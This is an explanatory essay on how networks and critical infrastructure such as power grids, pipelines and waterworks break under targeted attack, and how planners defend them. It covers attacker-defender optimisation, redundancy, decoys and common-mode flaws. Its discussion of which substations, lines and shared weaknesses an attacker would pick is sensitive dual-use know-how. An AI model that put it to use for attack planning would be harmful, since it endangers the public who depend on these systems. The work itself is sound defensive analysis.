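An attacker can do better than working through a fixed list of the best-connected nodes. The survey *Graph Vulnerability and Robustness* (2021) describes four standard rules for choosing which nodes to remove. The attacker can rank nodes by degree, which is a node's number of connections, or by betweenness, which counts how many of the shortest paths between other nodes run through it. The attacker can fix either ranking at the start or recalculate it after each removal.

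An attacker who ranks nodes by betweenness can find targets that a ranking by degree misses. If only one node connects two dense groups, with a single link to each, its two links put it at the bottom of a ranking by degree. But it ranks at or near the top by betweenness, because every path between the groups runs through it, and removing it splits the network in two.

Recalculating helps because each removal changes the ranking. Once the biggest hub is gone, its neighbours have one link fewer, and traffic between them has to take other paths. In *Attack vulnerability of complex networks*, Holme, Kim and colleagues tried all four rules on several network models, a network of scientific collaborations and one of Internet traffic. The recalculated rules often did more harm. An attacker with a good map can recalculate in advance, without watching the real network change.

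Both rankings score nodes one at a time, although the damage depends on which nodes disappear together. Morone and Makse (2015), in *Influence maximization in complex networks through optimal percolation*, proposed a score called collective influence that also takes account of a node's surroundings:

collective influence of node i = (k_i − 1) × sum of (k_j − 1) over all nodes j exactly ℓ steps away

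Here k is a node's degree and ℓ is a distance that the attacker chooses. When ℓ = 1, a hub with 20 links, all to dead ends, scores zero, because each dead end has one link and contributes 1 − 1 = 0. A node with only five links, each to a node with six, scores 4 × 25 = 100. Removing the hub would cut off only its 20 dead ends, while removing the smaller node would break paths in a well-connected part of the network.

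The exact problem is to find the smallest set of nodes whose removal shrinks the largest cluster below a chosen size, such as a tenth of the network. This problem is NP-hard, like finding the lowest-cost cut set, and researchers have recently trained neural networks to find good solutions. *Learning Network Dismantling Without Handcrafted Inputs* (2025) describes a program that removes one node at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every node based on the remaining network, then draws the node to remove according to those probabilities. Training rewards sequences of removals that keep the largest cluster small throughout the attack, not only at the end.

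*NetBreaker* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 methods, 12 of which involve learning, on 185 networks with between 14 and 1.69 million nodes. The learned methods did not consistently beat the strong older ones. This is mildly reassuring for defenders, because an operator who tests a network with several published rules probably gets a fair idea of the damage a better-equipped attacker could do using the same map. Such tests only cover damage that a map of links can show.

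Any attack must remove at least about a third of the nodes to break a random network of 10,000 nodes with four links each into small pieces. The network has 20,000 links, and removing s nodes leaves at least 20,000 − 4s of them. Small fragments of a large random network contain almost no closed loops, and a fragment without loops has one link fewer than it has nodes. Once the network is in small pieces, the 10,000 − s surviving nodes can therefore have hardly more than 10,000 − s links between them, so s must be at least about 3,333. When the same number of links is concentrated on hubs, removing 9.5% of the nodes is enough.

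### Whether real infrastructure fits the model

Critics have disputed how much of this applies to real systems. Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested nearly 1,000 networks from biology, technology, transport and social life. Only 4% met their strictest criteria for a scale-free structure. For most of the networks, a log-normal distribution fitted the degrees at least as well as a power law.

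This objection is a serious one against calling networks scale-free, but a weaker one against worrying about hubs. A log-normal distribution can also produce a few nodes with very many links. The network with two kinds of nodes doesn't follow a power law, yet it still falls apart when it loses its hubs. An operator needs to know whether a small share of nodes holds most of the link ends, and can check that without fitting a curve.

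Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, raised a more damaging objection by examining where the hubs are among the Internet's physical routers. A router can handle only so much traffic in total, so it can have a few fast links or many slow ones. Engineers put routers with a few fast links in the core and routers with many slow links at the edge, where they collect traffic from homes and offices. The routers with the most links are therefore at the edge, and losing one cuts off mainly its own customers.

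Doyle and colleagues compared networks whose nodes had exactly the same degrees but were connected differently. One arrangement, with hubs in the middle, was easy to break and could carry little traffic because the hubs became bottlenecks. Another, based on engineering constraints, carried far more and lost little when hubs disappeared. The formula with κ gives the same result for both, since it uses only the degrees and treats the links as otherwise random. Doyle and colleagues traced the Internet's real fragility to the protocols that all routers rely on, rather than to missing links.

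The map of 6,209 nodes had a different flaw. Each node was an autonomous system, a network under a single organisation that can contain hundreds of routers. Removing one means shutting down a whole Internet provider, which no single strike on a building would do. Commercial rules also limit which paths traffic can use. According to *Graph Metrics for Internet Robustness* (2021), two autonomous systems can communicate only if both have a permitted route to a common node, such as a shared provider. For example, a small company that buys Internet access from two large providers will not carry traffic between them, but a map that ignores these rules shows the company as a link between the two. Such a map can therefore include backup paths that nobody can use, which makes the network look less fragile than it is.

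Power grids fit the model badly for another reason. A blackout can begin with an overloaded line while every substation still has a path to every other. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, simulated random failures and several kinds of attack on 40 areas of the eastern US grid and on a standard test grid. They measured the damage by path length, loss of connections between generators and customers, and blackout size in a model of cascading failures.

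Attacks did more damage than random failures on all three measures, but which attack was worst depended on the measure. In individual simulations, the damage measured from the map of links correlated only mildly with the size of the blackout. The study concluded that judging a grid's vulnerability from its links alone can mislead. An attacker who picked the substations with the most lines might waste much of the effort, while one who could calculate the power flow would find better targets. The FERC study that counted nine critical substations used a power-flow analysis, so it does not have this weakness.

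The general claim that informed attacks do more harm than random losses still holds despite this criticism, but the numbers do not apply directly to real systems. A finding such as "removing 3% of the nodes breaks the network" describes a map of the system, and it applies to the real system only if that system fails by losing the connections shown on the map.

### Networks that depend on each other

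Most infrastructure also depends on other infrastructure. A substation needs signals from a communication network, which in turn needs electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) models this with two networks in which every node depends on one node in the other network. It uses the example of the Italian blackout of September 2003, when power failures disabled communication nodes, which caused more power failures.

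In their model, failures spread as follows:

1. Some nodes of A fail at random.
2. Nodes of A that have lost their connection to A's largest cluster fail too.
3. Every node of B that depends on a failed node of A fails.
4. Nodes of B that are now cut off from B's largest cluster fail, and so do the nodes of A that depend on them.
5. The process repeats until no more nodes fail.

Take networks whose links run between randomly chosen nodes, with mean degree k, and let S be the share of nodes still working at the end. In a single network, a node works if it has not failed itself and at least one of its links leads into the surviving cluster:

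S = (1 − f) × (1 − e^(−kS))

Here f is the share of nodes that failed at the start, and e^(−kS) is the probability that none of a node's links leads into the cluster. A node in the coupled system needs such a link in both networks, so the last factor appears twice:

S = (1 − f) × (1 − e^(−kS))²

With four links per node, the first equation has a solution above zero until f reaches 75%, but the second has one only until f reaches about 39%. In the single network, the surviving cluster shrinks gradually to nothing as f rises towards 75%. In the coupled system, about 31% of the nodes still work just below the threshold and practically none work just above it, so an operator watching the share of working nodes would get little warning.

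Buldyrev and colleagues found that a wide spread of degrees makes a single network more tolerant of random failures, but makes two networks that depend on each other less tolerant. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other, and it fails when that node does.

An attacker can also disable a hub by attacking something it depends on. If disabling a substation directly takes 10 units of effort and disabling the communication node it depends on takes 2, the attacker can stop the substation with 2 units of effort. Protecting a hub therefore requires protecting everything it cannot work without.

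The model assumes that every node depends completely on one other node and fails at once without it. Real dependence is usually weaker. A telephone exchange has batteries, and staff can operate some substations by hand when the signals stop. If a battery lasts longer than the power cut, the failure does not spread in step 3, but an attacker may be able to wait until such backups run out. Planners can now look for the best nodes to protect with search tools that cover several networks at once. *Deep-learning-aided dismantling of interdependent networks* (2026) presents one called MultiDismantler, which combines a neural network for graphs with learning by trial and error. It handled networks and removal costs that were not in its training, and it was also useful in a task where one side attacks interdependent infrastructure and the other protects it.

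### Rewiring a network to resist attack

An operator can make a network harder to break up without adding links. Schneider, Moreira and colleagues (2011), in *Mitigation of malicious attacks on networks*, began by replacing the threshold with a measure of how well a network holds together throughout an attack:

R = (1/N) × sum, for q from 1 to N, of s(q)

N is the number of nodes, and s(q) is the share of nodes in the largest cluster after the attacker removes the q best-connected ones. A star, in which every other node is linked only to a single hub, has an R close to zero because removing the hub disconnects all the remaining nodes. A network in which every node is linked to every other has an R of nearly 0.5, the highest possible value.

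Their procedure picks two links at random, say A–B and C–D, and swaps their ends to get A–C and B–D. Every node keeps the same number of links. The program then recalculates R, keeps the swap if R has risen, undoes it otherwise, and tries another pair. Schneider and colleagues applied this to the European power grid and a map of the Internet. According to lecture slides from the University of Cambridge, changing about 5% of the links increased robustness by 45 to 55%.

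The networks that best withstand attacks on their hubs are structured like an onion. The hubs link mainly to one another and form the core. Rings of nodes with fewer and fewer links surround it, and the nodes within each ring are connected to one another. If an attacker removes the core, the outer rings can stay connected through their own links. In an ordinary network with hubs, many nodes with few links are connected only through the core, so removing it separates them.

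According to the Cambridge slides, the rewiring left the break-up threshold unchanged. An attacker therefore needs about as many removals as before to destroy the network completely, but more of it keeps working until then. This helps when the attacker can make only a few strikes.

If designers can also choose how many links each node has, lecture slides from the University of Padua recommend a single hub, with an equal, smaller number of links for every other node, though cost often rules this out. The hub helps the network tolerate random failures. An attacker will remove it first, so the protection against attack comes from the evenly linked nodes that remain.

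Moving 5% of Europe's high-voltage lines would take years and a great deal of money, so a planner would more likely use the method to decide where to build new lines. The rewired network is also optimised only against an attacker who always removes the best-connected node. An attacker who learns of the change can instead rank nodes by betweenness, or cut the links that hold the outer rings together. The operator would have to recalculate R for each such attack and keep only the exchanges that help against the worst of them.

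## How planners compute the worst attack and the best defence

Ranking targets by their number of links or by the traffic through them gives only a guess at which losses would do the most damage. If planners can calculate how the operator would run the damaged system, they can find the worst attack with an attacker-defender model. In this optimisation model, an attacker picks the most damaging feasible attack, and the operator then runs the damaged system as well as possible. Planners can use the model to look for dangerous combinations of losses without testing every combination, and to compare a spare line with a stronger fence by the damage each would prevent.

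### The attacker's choice and the operator's response

The method starts with the operator. After an attack on a power grid, the operator still decides which generators to run, which lines to use and which customers to cut off, and picks the cheapest workable combination. The cost includes a penalty for every megawatt-hour that customers go without, which usually far outweighs the cost of fuel. The attacker moves first and tries to make even this cheapest response as expensive as possible. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, write the problem as

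worst cost = max over x in X of [ min over y in Y(x) of c · y ]

- x is the attack plan, with a 1 for each component that the attacker disables and a 0 for each of the others.
- X is the set of attack plans the attacker can afford, for instance all plans that hit at most four lines.
- y is the list of the operator's decisions: the output of each generator, the flow on each line and the demand left unmet.
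- Y(x) is the set of decisions still possible after attack x, given the limits of the surviving lines and the physics of power flow.
- c is the list of unit costs, so c · y is the total cost.

In the town that draws 100 MW over three lines of 50 MW each, an attacker who can cut two lines forces the operator to shed half the load. With a penalty of $1,000 per megawatt-hour shed, the worst attack costs $50,000 an hour.

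The worst attack on a real grid is hard to compute because the attacker maximises the same cost that the operator minimises. Brown and colleagues first keep an attacked line in the model but make it so expensive to use that the operator never would. They then use duality, a standard result in optimisation under which every linear cost minimisation of this kind has a matching maximisation with the same optimal value. They replace the operator's problem with this maximisation, so both levels maximise and ordinary software can solve them as one problem.

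The operator's problem can describe almost any system that carries something. *Assessing and Improving Operational Resilience of Critical Infrastructures and Other Systems* (Alderson, Brown and Carlyle, 2014) uses the Soviet railways of about 1955 as an example. In its model, the undamaged network can carry 163,000 tons from one end to the other, and the attacker removes sections of track to reduce that amount as much as possible.

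### Six attackers on a test grid

Salmeron, Wood and Baldick (2004), in *Analysis of Electric Grid Security Under Terrorist Threat*, applied the idea to a standard test grid with 2,850 MW of demand. They measured the attacker's budget in people. One person could cut an overhead line, or several lines on the same towers. Disabling a transformer took two people, and disabling a whole substation or a single bus (a point where lines, generators and customers connect) took three. They treated underground cables and generators as safe from direct attack, although an attacker could still disconnect a generator by destroying its bus.

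Their search worked in rounds:

1. Calculate the cheapest power flow with nothing damaged.
2. Give each component a value based on how much power passes through it, divided by the number of people needed to disable it.
3. Find the affordable set of components with the highest total value.
4. Remove that set, recalculate the power flow and record how much load the operator has to shed.
5. Update the values, rule out every plan already tried, and return to step 3.

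With six attackers, one plan destroyed a substation and three lines and cut off 1,258 MW, or 44.1% of the load. Another destroyed six lines and cut off 1,373 MW, or 48.2%. The second plan cut off more power at first, but crews in the model repair a line in 72 hours and need 768 hours, about a month, for a transformer or a large substation. When Salmeron and colleagues counted all the energy lost until the last repair, the worst plan they found struck one substation, a transformer in a second substation and one line. It left customers without 557,712 MWh.

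Salmeron and colleagues then made both substations invulnerable in the model and ran the search again. The attacker switched to two buses, and the loss fell by 51% to 272,160 MWh. Since a bus takes 360 hours to repair in the model, this still leaves 756 MW, more than a quarter of demand, unmet for 15 days. The model may also overstate the benefit, because no wall makes a substation invulnerable. The researchers mention redundancy as an alternative for the line, since a second line in a separate corridor would have much the same effect as hardening the first. But opening a new corridor is slow, difficult and expensive, so they considered hardening the substations more practical.

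They also joined two copies of the grid with three connecting lines, doubling the demand to 5,700 MW. Twelve attackers could then cut off 44.1% of the load, while six could cut off 48.2% on the single grid, possibly because each half of the double grid could help the other. But the merger helped small teams of attackers. Two attackers could do little damage to the single grid, but four could do more than twice as much to the double one, apparently because all four could attack the weak points of the same half. The researchers warned that this may not hold for other grids.

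The search does not prove that it has found the worst attack, so a defence based on it could overlook a worse one. In *Worst-Case Interdiction Analysis of Large-Scale Electric Power Grids*, Salmeron, Wood and Baldick (2009) used a method that also calculates an upper limit on the damage any attack in the model could do. They tested it on a regional US grid with more than 5,000 buses and nearly 70,000 MW of demand. For attacks meant to maximise the energy lost over the whole repair period, the method came within 1% of the limit in under an hour on a laptop. For attacks meant to maximise the immediate loss of power, the gap averaged 6.5%.

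The attacker's aim changed the choice of targets. The best plan found for cutting off the most power at once hit six lines, three buses and one substation, and shed nearly 8,400 MW. With the same budget, an attacker who wanted to maximise the total energy lost would destroy five substations. This raised the total energy lost from 232 to 1,095 GWh, although the immediate loss of power was smaller. A utility that stocks only spare line parts would therefore be well prepared for the first attack but not for the second. For this reason, a 2015 model in the same tradition covers spare transformers.

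### Choosing what to protect

Finding the worst attack does not by itself tell planners what to protect, because the attacker will choose again once the defences are in place. A defender-attacker-defender model adds a third, outer level for this choice:

best achievable cost = min over w in W of { max over x in X(w) of [ min over y in Y(x) of c · y ] }

Here w is a defence plan, with a 1 for each component the defender protects in advance, and W is the set of all plans within the defence budget. X(w) is the set of attacks still possible under w. The defender chooses first, the attacker sees that choice and responds, and the operator then runs what is left of the system as well as possible.

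In the town with three lines and an attacker who can cut two, protecting one line doesn't help, because the attacker cuts the other two and the town still loses 50 MW. Protecting two lines prevents the loss, because those two can carry 100 MW between them. Adding a fourth, unprotected line also prevents it, since two lines survive any two cuts. If the attacker can cut three, however, the town with four unprotected lines again loses 50 MW, while the town with two protected lines loses nothing. An extra line increases the number of cuts the attacker needs, whereas protected lines guarantee a minimum supply for as long as their protection holds.

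A computer can solve the three-level problem by building up a list of attacks:

1. Pick any affordable defence and calculate the worst attack against it.
2. Add that attack to the list.
3. Find the defence that does best against all the attacks on the list.
4. Calculate the worst attack against this new defence. If it does no more damage than the attacks already on the list, the defence is optimal. Otherwise, return to step 2.

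Brown and colleagues did this for the double test grid, with an attacker who can cut four lines and a defender who can protect eight. They allowed attacks only on lines and set the penalty for unmet demand at $1,000 per megawatt-hour, so a cost of $915,023 an hour means about 915 MW goes unmet.

| Lines protected | Cost of the worst attack that remains |
|---|---|
| None | $915,023 an hour |
| All four lines in the original worst attack, plus the best four others | $538,192 an hour |
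| The best eight lines | $421,028 an hour |

The middle row follows a natural rule of thumb: find the worst attack, block it completely, and spend what is left as well as possible. The resulting cost is almost 28% above the optimum because the attacker abandons the blocked attack. The best defence protects only two of the four lines in the original attack. The attacker ignores the other two because losing them does the most damage only when the protected two are lost as well.

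The rule of thumb still prevents about $377,000 an hour of damage, roughly three quarters of the $494,000 that the best plan prevents. Brown and colleagues point out that a real planner would probably do worse, because someone who relies on a rule for the first four lines is unlikely to choose the other four optimally.

For a similar reason, they object to the ranked lists of assets that military planners commonly use. A ranked list assumes that the best set of five things to protect is the best set of four plus one more. Suppose a town has one bomb-disposal truck. The best place for it is the centre. If the town buys a second, the best plan may be to station one on each side and leave the centre empty.

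The three-level problem is much harder than the two-level one. In 2009, Salmeron and colleagues still could not solve it for a full-sized grid. They suggested that utilities draw up several affordable defence plans and use the two-level model to calculate the worst attack against each. This finds the best of the proposed plans, which may not be the best possible.

### Where redundancy is cheap

Brown and colleagues also examined part of the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock of crude oil. In Louisiana, two storage sites feed a pipeline network that leads to four refineries, four ports and 14 export pipelines. The network can deliver oil in many ways, but all of the oil comes from the two storage sites, so destroying them stops all deliveries.

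They tested two defences, using capacities estimated from public sources. The first protected a "critical backbone" of components that kept both storage sites connected to many of the network's alternative routes. An attacker then had to destroy at least seven other components to reduce output below half. The second set up a security zone with a radius of ten miles around each storage site, which preserved three quarters of the capacity no matter how many attacks followed. Hardening the backbone made the existing redundancy useful, because the alternative routes had been worthless once the operator lost both storage sites.

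Brown and colleagues conclude that "reliability is not the answer" and argue that planners should protect groups of critical components instead of backing up the least reliable ones. In the waterworks, for instance, a second valve would have removed most of the risk of chance failure but left the attacker's easiest route, through the pumps, unchanged.

This is an argument against putting spares in the wrong places, and Brown and colleagues also found that adding a few alternative shipping routes to a supply chain, or moving reserve capacity to better places, can help a great deal at little cost. A company that has cut every unnecessary cost from its supply chain tends to end up with a network shaped like a tree, with exactly one route between any two sites, so breaking any link splits the network. Suppose ten warehouses stand in a chain with nine links. Adding a link between the two ends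 turns the chain into a ring, and an attacker then has to break two links instead of one to isolate a warehouse. In other infrastructure, the researchers found both extra capacity and hardening expensive.

Adding a line to a power grid can even reduce capacity. In an example from the 2009 paper, two lines connect the same two points, one with a limit of 100 MW and the other 10 MW. Their electrical properties are otherwise the same, so power divides equally between them. The large line alone can carry 100 MW. With both in service, each can carry only 10 MW before the small one overloads, so the total falls to 20 MW. An operator can avoid this by switching the small line off, and in thousands of runs Salmeron and colleagues never saw such an effect upset their results. But a planner would be wrong to count the small line as 10 MW of spare capacity.

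### More copies or better protection

So far, a protected component has been completely safe and an attacked one certain to fail. Contest models replace this with a probability that depends on how much each side spends. Levitin and Hausken (2008), in *Protection vs. redundancy in homogeneous parallel systems*, used such a model to study a defender who divides a fixed budget between building more copies and protecting each one. Xiao and Peng (2018), in *Trade-Off Between Redundancy, Protection, and Imperfect False Targets in Defending Parallel Systems*, use the same kind of formula for the probability that an attack destroys a copy:

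v = T^m / (T^m + t^m)

T is the attacker's effort against that copy, t is the defender's effort to protect it, and m, the contest intensity, determines how much advantage the larger effort gives. With m = 1, equal efforts give a 50% chance of destruction, and an attacker who makes three times the defender's effort succeeds 75% of the time.

Suppose the waterworks and its attacker each have a budget of 10. A pump costs 1 to build, and the town needs only one working pump. If the waterworks builds n pumps, it has 10 − n left for protection and spends (10 − n)/n on each. The attacker has to destroy every pump and spends 10/n on each. With m = 1, the chance that a given pump falls is

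v = (10/n) / (10/n + (10 − n)/n) = 10 / (20 − n)

If each attack succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance of losing all the pumps is v^n.

| Pumps | Chance that a given pump falls | Chance of losing all, separate contests | Chance of losing all, one contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.6% | 52.6% | 52.6% |
| 2 | 55.6% | 30.9% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 58.8% | 20.4% | 58.8% |
| 4 | 62.5% | 15.3% | 62.5% |
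| 5 | 66.7% | 13.2% | 66.7% |
| 6 | 71.4% | 13.3% | 71.4% |
| 8 | 83.3% | 23.3% | 83.3% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With separate contests, the first four spares reduce the risk from 53% to 13%. From the sixth pump on, the risk rises because each added pump leaves less money to protect the others. Ten pumps use up the whole budget, so the attacker is certain to destroy them all.

The last column assumes that a single contest decides whether all the pumps survive, as it would if they stood behind one fence or ran on the same control software. The defender then spends 10 − n on the shared barrier, the attacker spends 10 on getting through it, and the chance of losing everything is 10/(10 + 10 − n), the same fraction as before but without the power n. Each extra pump now raises that chance, because it leaves less to spend on the barrier and would not survive a breach. The defender's best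 choice is to build one pump and spend the remaining 9 on protecting it.

Xiao and Peng assume that a single attack can destroy at most one object, so their model belongs in the column for separate contests. *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems* (Hausken, 2007) also assumes independent components. Other researchers have studied shared outer defences, which the attacker has to break through before reaching the individual components. For a real system, the decision to buy more copies depends mainly on which column describes it better, and planners can't determine that from the contest formula.

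The benefit of extra copies also depends on the intensity m. If m rises to 2, the larger budget gives a bigger advantage, and the best number of pumps falls to four, with a 29% chance of losing them all. As m grows further, the side that spends more on a pump wins almost every time. The waterworks has spent part of its budget on building, so the attacker always outspends it and no number of pumps would help. Redundancy works best when each attack depends heavily on luck, because the attacker then has to be lucky several times. Nobody can look up m for a real fence or firewall, so such results are better for comparing strategies than for predicting losses.

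### Decoys, secrecy and surprise

A defender can also make the attacker waste effort on dummy targets. Suppose the waterworks builds one real pump and ten dummies at 0.3 each, which leaves 6 for protecting the real one. An attacker who cannot tell them apart does best to attack all eleven, spending about 0.91 on each. The chance of losing the real pump is then 0.91/(0.91 + 6), or 13%, about the same as with five real pumps. But if the attacker can recognise the dummies, he spends all 10 on the real pump, and the risk rises to 10/(10 + 6), or 62.5%. This is higher than the 53% for a single pump without dummies, because the money spent on dummies could have protected the real pump.

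In practice, decoys usually fall between these extremes. In Xiao and Peng's numerical examples, decoys were better value than extra copies when the attacker was unlikely to detect them. As detection became more likely, the best plan shifted towards fewer decoys and more copies. In *Intelligence and impact contests in systems with redundancy*, the attacker also has to divert part of the budget to finding out which targets are real, so even a decoy that the attacker eventually identifies may protect the real copies a little.

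Keeping real defences secret has a similar effect. Brown and colleagues modelled the border near Yuma, Arizona, where an infiltrator picks the route with the lowest chance of detection. With no new security measures, that chance was 0.04. Two checkpoints, an observation post, two road patrols, a helicopter and sensors on up to 15 stretches of road raised it only to 0.11, because the infiltrator could see them all and avoid most of them. One hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks raised it to 0.6.

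The researchers call the absolute figures questionable and consider only the comparison plausible. The 0.6 figure also applies only while the infiltrator keeps using the old route. The researchers expect infiltrators to catch on eventually, and suggest treating the problem as a repeated contest in which each side has to stay unpredictable.

A defender can keep some of the benefit of surprise by choosing at random. Suppose there are two equally good routes, and a patrol catches 60% of those who take the route it is watching. If everyone can see the patrol, infiltrators use the other route and the patrol catches nobody. If it secretly watches the same route every night, it catches 60% until infiltrators learn which route that is, and nobody after that. If it chooses a route by tossing a coin each night, it catches 30% on average, even when infiltrators know the method, as long as each night's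 result stays secret. The same applies to spares. An attacker who knows that a waterworks has a mobile reserve pump, but not where it is tonight, has to search for it or attack every possible location.

### How far the assumptions hold

Attacker-defender models usually assume a perfectly informed attacker. Brown and colleagues defend this as prudent, because an attacker who knows less can do no more damage than the model predicts. They also consider it fairly realistic. In about 70 case studies of weak points in infrastructure, they found that public sources often contained everything needed to plan a devastating attack.

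The assumption sets an upper limit on the damage only for attacks within the assumed budget. Nobody knows that budget, so both Salmeron's and Brown's groups advise running the model for a range of budgets. A component that appears in the worst attack at many budget levels is a better candidate for protection than one that appears only when the attacker has exactly six people.

Planning for the worst case can also distract from lesser ones, a pitfall of the method that Alderson (2024) lists in *Rethinking Vulnerability and Resilience for Critical Infrastructure*. The 2022 gunfire attack on the Moore County substations was far less severe than the worst possible attack on the eastern grid, and a plan designed only against the worst attack might have left those substations unprotected. Alderson also lists the choice of what to count as cost among the pitfalls. An operator's usual measure of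 cost may leave out much of what matters to society.

The grid models also leave out cascades. They measure the damage after the operator has restored all intact equipment to service. Salmeron and colleagues argued in 2009 that operators can overcome the effects of a cascade within hours or days, while replacing damaged transformers can take weeks or months. That is a good reason to ignore cascades when measuring the total energy lost, but not when asking whether an attack could black out a whole region on a freezing night. These models therefore cannot confirm or refute the claim that losing nine substations would black out the United States.

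Another objection is that real attackers do not optimise. In *Game Theoretic Risk Analysis of Security Threats*, Bier, Cox and Azaiez (2009) accept that game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, often assumes unrealistic powers of calculation and has had limited success in predicting behaviour in experiments. They recommend attacker-defender models as a compromise, because these account for the attacker's response to the defences but avoid endless reasoning about what each side believes the other believes.

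Their main target is the formula that many security agencies and companies have used to rank risks:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat here means the probability of an attack, and vulnerability means the probability that it succeeds. Suppose an attacker will strike one of two sites. An attack on the first succeeds with probability 0.9 and causes a loss of 100 if it does, while an attack on the second succeeds with probability 0.1 and causes a loss of 10. Multiplying the average probability of success by the average loss gives 0.5 × 55 = 27.5, but an attacker who picks the better target causes an expected loss of 0.9 × 100 = 90. Acting on a threat estimate can also make it wrong, because if the defender leaves a site open after rating an attack there as unlikely, an attacker who learns of this has a reason to attack it.

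Bier, Cox and Azaiez argue that defenders need reliability theory as well as game theory. To choose between attacks or defences, both sides need to know how likely each combination of attack and defence is to bring the system down. Engineers estimate those probabilities from system diagrams and failure data. A sensor may miss an intruder, a standby pump may fail to start, and a second pump may already be out for repair when the attack comes. Game theory can help predict which pump the attacker will choose, but the defender needs reliability theory to estimate whether the remaining pumps will then work.

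The assumption that matters most for redundancy is how many resources each attack requires. In the 2004 model, every extra line takes another person to cut. Salmeron and colleagues left out cyberattacks and assumed that the operator had already secured the computers that control the grid. If those computers share a flaw, an attacker who finds it may be able to open the circuit breakers on ten lines with little more effort than opening one. The set X would then contain attacks that the model's resource limit rules out, and the calculated worst case would be too mild.

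## How one shared weakness defeats every copy

A common-mode weakness is a flaw or dependency that all copies share, so one attack method works on every copy. The shared computer flaw that the model by Salmeron and colleagues leaves out is an example. The beta factor does not measure the risk of such an attack, because it covers only chance failures.

### What copies have in common

The copies in a redundant system often share more than their operator realises. The three pumps at the waterworks could have any of these in common:

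- Location. All three stand in one building, so an intruder who gets in can reach them all.
- Software. Their controllers run the same program, with the same flaws.
- Supplier. One company sends the updates for all three, and whoever breaks into that company can tamper with them.
- Credentials. The same password opens every controller.
- Control centre. One desk can switch off all the pumps, which is convenient for the operator and for anyone who takes over the desk.
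- Staff. One technician holds the keys to all three, and an attacker could bribe, threaten or deceive that person.

Much of this sharing saves money. Identical pumps need only one stock of spare parts and one training course, and a single control room needs fewer people on the night shift. These savings grow with the number of pumps, so an operator who adds spare pumps has more reason to make them alike.

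### What a shared flaw saves the attacker

A simple model with invented numbers shows how sharing changes the attacker's costs. Disabling n pumps one by one costs nc, where c is the cost of each separate attack. Finding a shared flaw costs s, and using it costs m per pump. The attacker takes the cheaper way:

attack cost = the smaller of nc and s + nm

With c = 10, s = 30 and m = 1, the costs are as follows.

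| Pumps | One by one | Through the shared flaw | Attacker pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 31 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 32 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 33 | 30 |
| 4 | 40 | 34 | 34 |
| 5 | 50 | 35 | 35 |
| 10 | 100 | 40 | 40 |

Each of the first three pumps adds 10 to the attacker's cost. The fourth adds 4 and every later one adds 1, so redundancy adds little protection beyond the third pump. Exploiting the shared flaw becomes cheaper than attacking each pump separately once the number of pumps, n, exceeds s/(c − m), here 3.3.

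An attacker may also search for a flaw and find none. Suppose the search costs 30 whether or not it succeeds, and it succeeds half the time. If it fails, the attacker disables the pumps one by one. With six pumps, searching first costs 63 on average, compared with 60 for attacking the pumps directly. With seven pumps, searching first costs 68.5 on average, compared with 70 for attacking directly. Extra copies therefore give an attacker more reason to look for a shared flaw.

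The flaw can be worth finding even if each plant has few copies, because other plants may use the same equipment. If 100 waterworks each have three pumps, all with the same controller, the search costs 0.3 per waterworks. Stopping one waterworks then costs 3.3 instead of 30, and it can't make up the difference by adding a few more of the same pumps.

An operator can still raise m. If the controllers accept commands only from someone standing next to them, an attacker has to visit every pump, and m might rise to 9. Using the flaw would then save the attacker money only if there were more than 30 pumps to stop. The model also leaves out time. An operator who sees the first pump stop may disconnect the others before the attacker reaches them, which gives the attacker a reason to strike them all at once.

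### Backup paths with the same weakness

Krause, Danziger and Zlatić (2015) point out in *Optimal redundancy against disjoint vulnerabilities in networks* that a backup path between two nodes in a network is also not enough if it and the main path depend on nodes with the same vulnerability. They give every node a colour that stands for its vulnerability, such as its owner, its location or a material it relies on. Two nodes are colour-avoiding connected if, for every colour, at least one path between them contains no node of that colour. They assume the two end nodes are secure, so those nodes' colours don't count.

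Suppose a substation reaches its control centre over three separate paths, through routers from makers A, B and C. In one layout, the first path uses routers from A and B, the second from A and C, and the third only from A. A flaw in A's routers cuts all three, and a fourth path through A's routers would not help. In another layout, the paths use A and B, B and C, and A and C. A flaw in any one maker's routers then leaves one path working, even though every path contains routers that could fail. Both layouts have three separate paths, so counting paths does not distinguish them. *Color-avoiding percolation in edge-colored Erdős-Rényi graphs* (2022) makes the same point about k-connectivity, a standard measure that requires k separate paths but ignores what they have in common.

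To find the largest group of nodes that can avoid every colour, Krause and colleagues proceed in three steps:

1. Delete all nodes of one colour and find the largest cluster among the rest.
2. Put the nodes back and repeat this for every other colour.
3. Keep the nodes that, for each colour, either belong to the cluster found or have a link to it.

The link in step 3 matters because every node disappears when its own colour is deleted.

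For random networks, they also derived how many links this takes. A random network has a large cluster only if its nodes have more than one link on average. With C equally common colours, deleting one colour removes 1/C of the nodes, so the mean number of links per node, k, has to satisfy

k × (1 − 1/C) > 1, so k > C/(C − 1)

The last column below shows the results of their formulas for the earlier comparison's random network, which has four links per node. Without an attack, 98% of its nodes belong to the largest cluster.

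| Colours | Links per node must exceed | Nodes that can avoid any one colour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no number is enough | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 63% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 79% |
| 10 | 1.11 | 88% |
| Every node different | 1 | 90% |

Even if every node has its own colour, the share stays below 98%, because a node with a single useful link can connect only through the neighbour at the other end. Scale-free networks have many such nodes. Krause and colleagues found that scale-free networks do worse on this measure than random networks with the same mean number of links, although they withstand random failures better.

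They then tested a map of 49,743 autonomous systems, the separately run networks that make up the Internet, and coloured each by its country of registration. The imagined attacker was a government that reads all traffic through its own country's networks. A sender can defeat this attacker by splitting a message into pieces that reveal nothing separately and sending them along different paths, so that no government can read enough of them to recover the message. Only 26,228 networks, or 52.7%, belonged to the largest group that could do this. The share was 89% for networks registered in Russia but 25% for those in the United States, partly because the US has so many networks close together that a message from one often has to cross other American networks first, whichever path it takes.

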